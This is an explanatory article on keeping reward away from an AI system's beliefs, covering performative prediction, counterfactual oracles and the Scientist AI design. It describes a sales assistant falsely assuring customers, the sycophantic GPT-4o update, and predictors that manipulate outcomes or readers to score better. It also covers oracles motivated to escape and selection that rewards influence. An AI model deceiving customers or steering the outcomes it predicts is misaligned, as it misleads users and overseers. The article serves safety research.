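# Separating belief formation from action selection in AI systems

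## What does it mean to separate belief from action in an AI system?

An AI system that makes decisions needs an estimate of how things are and a way of choosing what to do. Most current systems learn both through the same training process. Some researchers want to separate the two. The system would learn about the world only by predicting data and correcting its errors. Reward, a score that training pushes a system to increase, would shape only what the system does. These researchers hope such a system would keep accurate beliefs even when an inaccurate claim would receive more reward, and that its predicting part would never develop aims of its own.

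### A shopping assistant and a missing fact

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that help customers in a virtual marketplace. The customer sees only the price of each product. The assistant has a table of features, such as whether a device supports 5G, but sometimes an entry is missing. Suppose training rewards the assistant whenever a customer leaves pleased, and a customer who wants 5G asks about the cheapest phone, whose 5G entry is blank.

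When a customer asks whether a phone has 5G, the assistant assigns a probability to that, say 0.3, and produces a reply, perhaps "Yes, this one has 5G." The reward depends on the customer's mood, which a "yes" at the lowest price will improve regardless of whether the phone has 5G or what probability the assistant assigned. Liang and colleagues measured the probability and the reply separately. They asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers, then had a second language model classify what the assistant had told the customer. Training on customer satisfaction made unfounded assurances far more common.

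A system's belief here means the probability it assigns to a statement, measured from its predictions or internal activity. Some scholars hold that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, but this minimal definition requires only a measurable probability and makes no claim about consciousness. A system's world model is the part that predicts what is true or what will happen. Its policy is the part that selects actions, which for a language model include the words it outputs. In the shopping case, the 0.3 comes from the world model and the "yes" comes from the policy.

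### How one network comes to hold both

A language model is a neural network, a large arithmetic function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, mostly from the web. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training software then computes the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

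That calculation doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A network that predicts text about phones well has to encode a good deal about phones, and in this sense pretraining builds a world model, though it models the world indirectly, through text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an overview from a research organisation that works on separated designs, points out that a language model's raw probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, which is different from the probability that a claim in the text is true. For example, a popular falsehood can be a very likely continuation.

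*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares the output of a pretrained model with that of a model that has gone through those stages. Both models had the fact needed to complete the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a stray search query. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, gives the name and the dates in two sentences and stops.

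The later stages usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but on a much narrower set of texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to give any reply a single score. The language model then generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the replies instead of a reward model. For example, if the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs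 tests on what the model wrote.

In textbook reinforcement learning, a policy starts from random weights and learns everything by trial and error, but in RLHF, as Lambert explains, the policy starts as the pretrained model. The same network that learned to predict text now produces outputs that count as actions, so one set of weights contains both the world model and the policy.

This is why a reward update can change either the network's beliefs or its behavior. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" when a customer asks whether the phone has 5G, and the customer is delighted. The update adjusts whichever weights make "yes" more likely in that situation. Some may affect only tone or sales patter. Others may encode the network's estimate of which phones have 5G, because raising that estimate also makes "yes" more likely. The gradient does not distinguish between these two groups of weights.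 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers train language models end to end, without separate components for explaining the data and for answering questions from that explanation.

Shared weights make damage possible, but how much occurs has to be measured. Tülu 3's developers ran reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone and, by Lambert's account, the model kept its abilities across a broad set of other tasks. But reward now plays a larger part in training than it used to. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR popular in early 2025, used only about 5% of its compute on the stages after pretraining, and Lambert says that share has risen steeply since.

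### The KL penalty

Developers already have one common restraint on what reward can do. The KL penalty is a training cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they match. Training then maximises

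average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model),

where the developer chooses β. For a prompt x and a reply y, the best possible policy under this rule has a simple form:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In a made-up example, the reference model answers "yes" to the 5G question 10% of the time, and "yes" earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. The share of "yes" answers rises to about 45% with β at 0.5, and to about 94% with β at 0.2. The formula does not include whether the phone has 5G. The penalty slows all movement away from the reference model, without distinguishing changes of style from changes of fact.

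The KL penalty also compares only outputs. Two networks can give nearly the same answers to the training prompts and still differ internally, so the world model may have changed even when the KL value is small. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because their training runs grew longer and program-checked rewards seemed harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

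### Looking for a belief inside the network

If a model's output is unreliable evidence of what it predicts, researchers can look at its internal activity. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A representation is the pattern by which activations encode something about the input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property of the input from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses.

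To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model and record its activations, often at the last token of each statement, as in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They fit a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, then apply it to statements it has not seen. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such probe, by Bürger and colleagues, that sorted unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

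A figure like that shows that the information is present in a form a simple classifier can detect, but not that the model uses it as a belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that a probe can learn the sorting task by itself and so reveal little about what the representation encodes. For the shopping assistant, a probe reading is a second check on the 0.3, alongside the multiple-choice answer.

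### What could go wrong, and how to tell

Two worries motivate the separation. One is that reward could corrupt beliefs, as described above. The estimate of which phones have 5G drifts upward because optimistic estimates earn more reward. The other is that reward could give a predictor goals. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A classifier that learns only to match its data has no such preference, but it would if its designers counted errors on one class double. They argue that a model of human text likewise has no goals, and that instruction tuning and RLHF typically give it some.

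The argument has a weakness, which its proponents concede. Human text often describes people pursuing goals, and a pretrained model can imitate them if a prompt provides a suitable context. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats imitation as a separate source of unintended goals, which reward then amplifies. Keeping reward away from the world model would not remove that source.

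People who discuss the effects of reward often run together three outcomes that call for different remedies. The numbers below are again invented.

| What training on customer satisfaction did | Probability given to "this phone has 5G" | Answer to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost its belief | Rose from 0.3 to 0.9 | "Yes" |
| The model kept its belief and reports something else | Still 0.3 | "Yes" |
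| The model acquired a goal of pleasing customers | Either of the above | "Yes" here, and elsewhere whatever pleases most |

The customer hears the same word each time, but the remedy differs. If the model no longer has the belief, questioning it won't recover the belief, and the developer needs data about phones. If the model still has the belief, somebody may be able to read it from the activations or train the model to report it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* discusses the problem of getting a model's outputs to reflect what it internally represents, which it calls "eliciting latent knowledge", and does not claim to have solved it. The problem also matters to researchers who plant false facts in models. Training might teach a model to act as if a statement were true without believing it, so *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines internal representations as well as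 behaviour.

A goal is harder to identify than either, since a system can have one whether its beliefs are intact or damaged. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that reliably brings about a result that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. One false "yes" is poor evidence of such a goal. It would be much better evidence if an assistant flattered one customer, alarmed another and withheld a fact from a third, and the customer ended up pleased every time.

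Real incidents are seldom easy to classify as failures of belief or of action. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, and Lambert cites a reply that endorsed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. The transcript alone is not enough to determine whether the update changed what the model represented as true or only what it would tell a user.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

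The idea is older than language models. In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom argued that it seems easier to specify the goal of answering a question accurately, within a few seconds and with a fixed set of circuits, than the goal of remaking the world well. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits him with naming such a system an "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this raises considerable problems of control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) described one of these problems, which is that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate the people who read their answers. One of the paper's two remedies was an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. These authors mostly assumed a finished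 system with motives and asked how to contain it. The current Scientist AI programme, led by Yoshua Bengio, instead tries to train a predictor in which motives are unlikely to form.

### Three places for a wall

Designers can put the barrier between reward and belief in the objective, in the time horizon or in the parameters.

A wall in the objective means that training rewards only accuracy. If the system gives a phone a 0.3 probability of having 5G, its score depends on whether about three in ten of the phones it rates 0.3 turn out to have 5G, not on whether the customer is pleased. Whether a system has this wall depends on what the score measures, and the algorithm's name is a poor guide to that. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), for example, describes a method that uses reinforcement learning but computes the reward by comparing the model's guess at a missing passage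 with the real one. RLVR is a mixed case because its checker rewards correct answers but usually ignores how the model reached them and how confident it was. The drawback of this wall is that a pure predictor doesn't sell phones, so something else has to talk to the customer.

Another place to put the wall is the time horizon. Under myopic training, each step is rewarded only for its immediate evaluation, not for later consequences. An assistant trained this way gets no reward for making customers dependent on it so that they return next month. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) combines this wall with the previous one by using a training signal that depends only on the accuracy of the current prediction. On its own, though, a short horizon does little to help the 5G customer, because standard RLHF already treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode,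 and the false "yes" pleases immediately.

Separating the parameters leaves the reward unchanged but limits which weights it can train. The designer gives the world model and the policy separate weights, feeds the world model's output to the policy, and blocks the reward gradient from flowing back into the world model. Rewards for pleasing customers therefore can't change the assistant's estimate for the phone, which stays at 0.3 until new data about phones arrive. The policy can still answer "yes", but a supervisor can read the 0.3 estimate in the world model, which the sales reward hasn't trained, and compare it with what the customer was told.

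## Does training only for accurate prediction remove the incentive to influence the world?

Rewarding only accuracy keeps the customer's mood out of the score, but it protects a belief only if the honest report always scores highest. Designers can arrange that for a question like whether a phone has 5G, because the prediction doesn't affect the answer. But people respond to many of the forecasts they want most, and their responses change the event being forecast. A predictor can then score better by making the world easier to predict. Whether it learns to do so depends largely on how its developers train and select it.

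### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a number. The rule is proper if no report gives a forecaster a higher expected score than its true belief does, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The pretraining loss is the negative of this score, so ordinary pretraining already uses a strictly proper scoring rule. The quadratic score is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

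Suppose a predictor believes there is a 0.3 probability that a phone has 5G. If it reports 0.3, its expected quadratic score is 0.58. If it reports 0.9, it scores 0.98 when the phone has 5G and −0.62 when it doesn't, so its expected score is −0.14. The expected logarithmic score is also higher for the honest report, at about −0.61 compared with −1.64 for the exaggerated one.

However, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*, every strictly proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts a higher expected score when the true probabilities are more extreme. Under the quadratic score, for example, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.82 for a 90% event. This difference is harmless as long as the forecaster can't change the probabilities.

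### When the forecast changes the event

In performative prediction, making a prediction can change the probability of the event it predicts. In one of Hudson's examples, inflation forecasts affect what consumers do and therefore affect inflation. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterance", a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that changes the world instead of describing it.

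For a made-up case, imagine a shop that publishes the probability that a phone will sell out this week. Some customers hurry when the number is high. If the shop announces p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7).

Raising the announced probability by ten percentage points raises the true probability by two and a half points. The only announcement that is still correct after customers have read it is 0.70. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a report a fixed point and uses it as the standard of honesty, because it matches what the predictor believes given that it has made that report. In the shop's case, the fixed point does not earn the best score.

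| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Expected score for announcing the true probability | Deduction for the gap | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0.5800 | 0 | 0.5800 |
| 0.75 | 0.7125 | 0.5903 | 0.0028 | 0.5875 |
| 0.80 | 0.7250 | 0.6013 | 0.0113 | 0.5900 |
| 0.85 | 0.7375 | 0.6128 | 0.0253 | 0.5875 |
| 0.90 | 0.7500 | 0.6250 | 0.0450 | 0.5800 |

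Moving the announcement from 0.70 to 0.80 improves the score by about 0.021 because the sell-out becomes more certain, and worsens it by about 0.011 because the announcement is less accurate. The best-scoring predictor therefore announces 0.80 for an event whose probability is 0.725, even though it is not rewarded for selling phones. The logarithmic score has the same flaw in a milder form. The best announcement under it is about 0.77, which makes the true probability about 0.72.

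Hurrying a few customers does little harm. The concern is about far more capable predictors whose answers people trust on important matters. Hudson's extreme case is that a dead person is much easier to predict than a live one.

### How large the error can get

With two outcomes, a short formula explains why honesty fails. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is p. As the announcement rises, the expected score changes at the rate

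G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × G′(p).

The part containing f(p) − p pulls the report towards the truth and is zero at a fixed point. The part containing f′(p) is the gain from influence, and it usually isn't zero there. In the shop's case it equals 0.2 at 0.70, so the score still rises as the report moves away from the honest value.

A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can thus be the best report only by coincidence. Either the announcement must have no influence at that point, or the honest score must reach its minimum there, as the quadratic score does at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if one draws f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that any such fixed point is also the best-scoring report is zero. The result covers every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule, so swapping one standard rule for another doesn't help.

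They also put an upper limit on the error. The gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting true probability is at most the steepness of f, times the slope of G, divided by the curvature of G. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, this limit is the steepness of f times the distance of the report from 0.5. The shop's predictor has the largest error the limit allows, since its report of 0.80 differs from the true probability of 0.725 by 0.075, which equals 0.25 × 0.3. Because of this limit, the error is small when a forecast has little influence, as with forecasts that few people read.

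For two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a G whose slope is always tiny compared with its curvature. An exponential curve has this property, but it makes the stakes very uneven. With the shop's f, a rule that holds the error to one percentage point penalizes a small misreport near two thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. Holding the error to a tenth of a point raises the ratio to roughly a billion billion. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another, and that a model trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They proved that every rule with comparable accuracy also has very uneven stakes.

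Even that repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Some error remains under any proper scoring rule, and the smallest achievable error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. In a simulation of 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes each, using the quadratic score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the resulting true distribution and 0.15 away from the fixed point. These were simplified worlds with linear reactions, so the figures give only a rough idea of how large the errors might be.

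### Training procedures that lead to a fixed point

The analysis so far concerns the report with the highest expected score, but many training procedures do not search for that report. Suppose the shop refits its predictor every week to the sell-outs that followed last week's forecast. After an announcement of 0.50, the true probability is 0.65. The refitted predictor announces 0.65, which raises the true probability to 0.6875, and the next announcement raises it to about 0.697. The sequence settles at 0.70 because each refit treats the outcomes as given, even though the announcement helped to cause them.

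Gradient descent on observed outcomes does the same thing in smaller steps. The shop announces a forecast, waits, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the forecast closer to what happened. The update treats the outcome as a fixed number, so it doesn't account for how the forecast affected customers. This amounts to an implicit stop-gradient, an operation that passes a signal forward through a network but blocks the training update that would flow back. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such updates converge to a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough. They also found that prediction market prices end up close to a fixed point when each trader is small.

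Other training algorithms restore the incentive to influence the outcome. A policy gradient, a common reinforcement learning method, tries out different reports and reinforces those that score well. With the same scoring rule and the same customers, it would train the shop's predictor to report 0.80. A system that learned the average score of every possible announcement and then picked the highest would do the same. A safety case for a predictor therefore needs to specify the training algorithm as well as the proper scoring rule, because the algorithm determines whether the predictor gains from influence.

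Even gradient descent on observed outcomes doesn't guarantee how the trained network will behave later. Hudson lists several ways the incentive could return even when no gradient passes through outcomes. The network might learn to search, comparing possible forecasts by their expected scores. Developers or markets might select among predictors by results. Or a network trained only on historical data, which its forecasts couldn't affect, might generalise differently once people read its forecasts. It might also generalise well. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a predictor that simply matches its forecast to its world model, and the only stable reports for such a system are fixed points.

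### Several honest forecasts

Fixed points need not be unique. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and the probability of a run after an announcement of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be accurate if it announced a probability of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Readers will stay calm if it announces 0.1 and rush to the bank if it announces 0.9, so it could honestly publish either.

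Accuracy is not a good basis for choosing among honest reports. An honest report of 0.1 gets the same quadratic score as an honest 0.9, and an honest 0.6 scores worse than both because it leaves the outcome more uncertain. The outcome is worse if the predictor searches over all reports instead of only the honest ones, because its score is then highest when it announces a run with certainty, after which the probability of a run is about 0.95.

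Nothing in a training procedure that settles on fixed points favours calm over panic, but the procedure still ends at one of them. Repeated refitting drifts to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above, so whether the depositors stay calm or panic depends on the predictor's initial guess. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this freedom to choose between fixed points is the real danger. Picking one self-fulfilling answer over another, by any rule, is a decision about the world, and a capable system might learn to skew the rule towards outcomes it favours.

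A forecast can also be accurate after it is announced and still be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that developers can always efficiently find predictors that shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of validity. It also gives simple examples in which such predictions exactly match the resulting probabilities but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

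### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which removes the feedback by being trained only when nobody reads its answer. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would gain the greatest possible reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

1. People ask about a quantity F that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer o.
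2. With some small probability, a chance event called an erasure occurs.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated judge waits for F to become known and rewards the oracle with a proper score S(F, o).

The oracle's reward is I × S(F, o), where S scores its answer o against the outcome F, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle cannot gain reward by manipulating readers, because it has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the answer. The answer affects the reward only when it is erased, and an erased answer cannot affect F, so the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure.

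*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary and counterfactual oracles using graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary public forecast, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward, so the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world. In the paper's example, an oracle predicts that a share will be worthless within a week. If people trust the oracle enough, the prediction may quickly bankrupt the company, and the oracle then earns full reward for its accuracy. In the counterfactual design, the answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on a second copy of the world in which nobody read the answer. No path therefore runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward.

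In practice, the design requires an automated judge that is immune to manipulation. People must also carry out whatever the question presupposes even when an erasure has hidden the answer. A question about a medical treatment, for example, is useful only if somebody then tests the treatment. Finally, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the first oracle anticipated this, its answer would account for people reading the second oracle's reply, and the influence would return through that reply.

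A simulation shows that training a predictor only on questions whose answers are erased can leave it inaccurate when its answers are published. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the answer was erased, the first company earned 25, the next 24, and so on down to 0. When the answer was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network trained only on erased questions, and its error fell to zero on those but never on published ones.

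For the company that would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, as designed. People read the prediction and the company earns 7.8, so the published answer is wrong. A forecast that allowed for its own publication would be 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

Heitzig objects that a person who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the premise that nobody reads it is false. Where the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the counterfactual answer describes a situation that won't occur. The objection is decisive for the bank's depositors, who need to know what will happen after the newspaper prints its forecast. It matters much less where readers can do little about the event, and someone deciding whether to intervene may want to know what would happen if nobody reacted.

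Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that those people have judged safe. This blocks elaborate manipulation but still allows self-fulfilling answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

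Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. The newspaper would publish the probability of a bank run if the central bank guarantees deposits and the probability if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the event only through that decision, then fixing the decision removes the influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that, for a given causal graph, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the predicted quantity doesn't depend on the forecast once the decision is fixed. When this condition holds, the correct forecast is also unique.

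When someone uses forecasts to choose between actions, the predictor gains a new incentive to influence that choice. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a good outcome has a probability of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. An honest predictor leads the decision-maker to take the better action and has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If it falsely reports a probability of 0.2 for the good outcome under the better action, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the better action.

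Hudson's remedy is to consult at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering people to a more predictable action then raises every predictor's score equally, so the gain cancels. Hudson proved that, under suitable decision rules, this leads the decision-maker to the best action, and that only zero-sum competition can do so. In toy experiments, it also removed manipulation that predictors had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive. However, the main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes.

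### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that answers influence readers, but proposes removing the oracle's choice between answers. For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. Announcing 0.8 would too, but that outcome is unstable. The oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

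It isn't enough that the true probability, once people have read the set, lies somewhere inside it. The set containing only 0.1 passes that test, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. Heitzig asks for more. Readers may narrow a set down and act on any part of it. The answer must therefore consist of exactly those probabilities that can result when a reader adopts some part of it:

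C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event when the answer is C′, and the subsets include the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle reports the one contained in all the others. This smallest set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because enlarging C can only enlarge the set of values f(C′). The computation starts with the probability that follows a refusal, then repeatedly adds the probabilities that follow from every subset of the set built so far. If nobody's reaction to the answer changes the event, the reported set contains a single probability.

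The result is easiest to interpret when the oracle must give an interval. Under mild assumptions about how readers react, one endpoint is the probability if the oracle refuses to answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach from that probability. For a founder who satisfies those assumptions and whose chances are 0.4 if the oracle refuses, the interval runs from 0.1, the self-fulfilling value, to 0.4.

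Heitzig also works through an example that shows the drawbacks, in which the founder is unsettled by ambiguity. The smallest set then covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the baseline of 0.4 lies on the pessimistic side of the tipping point. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value gives 0.10 to 0.90, which treats the possibilities evenly but gives the founder very little information.

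The oracle no longer has a choice, but its designers still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and they decide what form an answer may take. Those decisions are at least public and fixed in advance, and Heitzig offers the rule to the Scientist AI programme as a tie-break for its procedure outside the predictor. Estimating f is a harder problem, because the method needs the founder's reaction to every answer the oracle might give, including refusals and odd subsets, but an outcome can be observed only for the answer it actually gave. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

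### Selection outside the loss function

A predictor trained by gradient descent on observed outcomes, with a proper score, can still end up exploiting its influence if something other than the gradient decides which predictors survive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in deliberately tiny environments. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on the accuracy of its click predictions can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

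In their supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The learner can thus improve its later score by making a worse prediction now. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this, because no individual update reflects the later benefit.

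The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has easier targets by the time of the comparison, so it ranks higher and the method copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function had not changed.

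The same happened in a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now but takes away a full point at the next step. The agents were trained only on immediate reward, so they should always have defected. The baseline agents did so without the outer layer of selection, but with it they often cooperated. One form of Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, settled into cooperation in three of five runs even without an outer layer, although it gave later rewards no weight. Its current move was correlated with its previous one, so cooperating looked better than it was.

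As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each sacrifice. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the baseline level, except in some small populations that the method compared at every step.

It did not work well in their simulated news service. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly accurate before it can benefit from influence. The simulation assumed that articles alter users' interests, so it shows how selection can amplify that effect but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

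The mechanism is common outside these toy examples. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a search over training settings that keeps the one with the highest accumulated score. Such a search favours algorithms that find 0.80 in the shop example, even if every algorithm trains on a proper score. How strongly it favours them is uncertain. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that outer loops of this kind may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. For example, a developer who compares five candidate models once a year selects far more weakly than an algorithm that replaces a fifth of its learners every few steps.

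There is little evidence on language models. A model that learns from text people have already written cannot change that text, so pretraining gives it no direct practice in influencing what it predicts. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises a more speculative possibility, by analogy with the 2020 tests, but doesn't demonstrate it. A language model might adopt functional decision theory, which amounts to cooperating with future copies of itself, and accept a worse prediction now to make later examples easier.

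*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a later post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. It reports no results, and no one seems to have published any since. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so an experimenter has to find a way to give an already trained model the goal. A prompt could do this, but the result might depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model on immediate reward inside the test would be cleaner, and the post's author would treat a failure there as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. Even so, a model that cooperates with its future self may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. One suggestion in the discussion is to run the test in an invented language, different enough from anything the model has read that simple imitation could not explain the result.

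## How could a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

A predictor has a stake in an outcome if its training or selection has favoured forecasts that bring the outcome about. Two research programmes aim for a predictor with no such stake. The first uses a pretrained language model as it stands and relies on the choice of prompt. The second, Scientist AI, would train a predictor from scratch on rewritten text, under rules that keep the effects of its forecasts out of its training.

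### Choosing what a pretrained model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text that exists in the world. A user conditions the model by giving it part of a document and letting it predict the rest. For help with a hard research problem, the user might supply the title, author and date of a paper that solves it, and the model would continue with what that author would probably have written. The model doesn't need a goal of helping, because it only has to predict the writing of someone who does useful work.

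The approach doesn't require extracting what the model itself represents as true. Its main danger is that the predicted author may not be a person. Suppose the prompt describes a paper from 2035 that solves a famous problem. In this invented example, AIs write one in ten papers on the subject that year and solve the problem in one out of five of theirs, while human authors solve it in one out of a thousand. The chance that an AI wrote the paper is then about 96%. If that AI is likely to be misaligned, an accurate prediction will contain whatever a misaligned AI would put in such a paper, including text meant to manipulate its readers. The predictor can produce this text even if it has no goals of its own.

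Harder requests make the problem worse because fewer people could have fulfilled them. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking only for work that skilled people could plausibly do, and adding context that makes a human author likely, such as an early date. But a model that predicts well may detect that a document's ideas seem too new for its date. The researchers therefore recommended the approach for work at or slightly above human level.

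A model that imitates a human author can also take on human goals. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), points to self-preservation and control over one's circumstances as pervasive themes in human writing. In the phone shop, a prompt that looks like a sales chat produces what a salesperson would say, which may well be "yes". A prompt that looks like a laboratory report will probably produce a more accurate answer, but the model is still estimating how the report continues rather than whether the phone has 5G.

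### Rewriting a sentence as evidence

Scientist AI starts from the difference between what people say and what is true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that ordinary training treats text as a description of the world, when it is a record of what people chose to say about it. Even when a statement is false, it is true that somebody made it.

A retailer's website might contain the sentence "The A3 phone supports 5G." In ordinary pretraining, the network adjusts its weights to make those words more likely. In the Scientist AI design, software first rewrites the sentence as "On 4 May 2026, the retailer's product page stated: 'The A3 phone supports 5G.'" The new sentence is true even if the phone doesn't support 5G. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization and the resulting record a communication act.

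They reserve the plain form, without a speaker, for direct measurements, the output of programs that have actually run, proved statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. A test log showing that the A3 connected to a 5G network could enter the data as a fact. Most other text enters as a record that someone said it, including text that is neither true nor false. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello.

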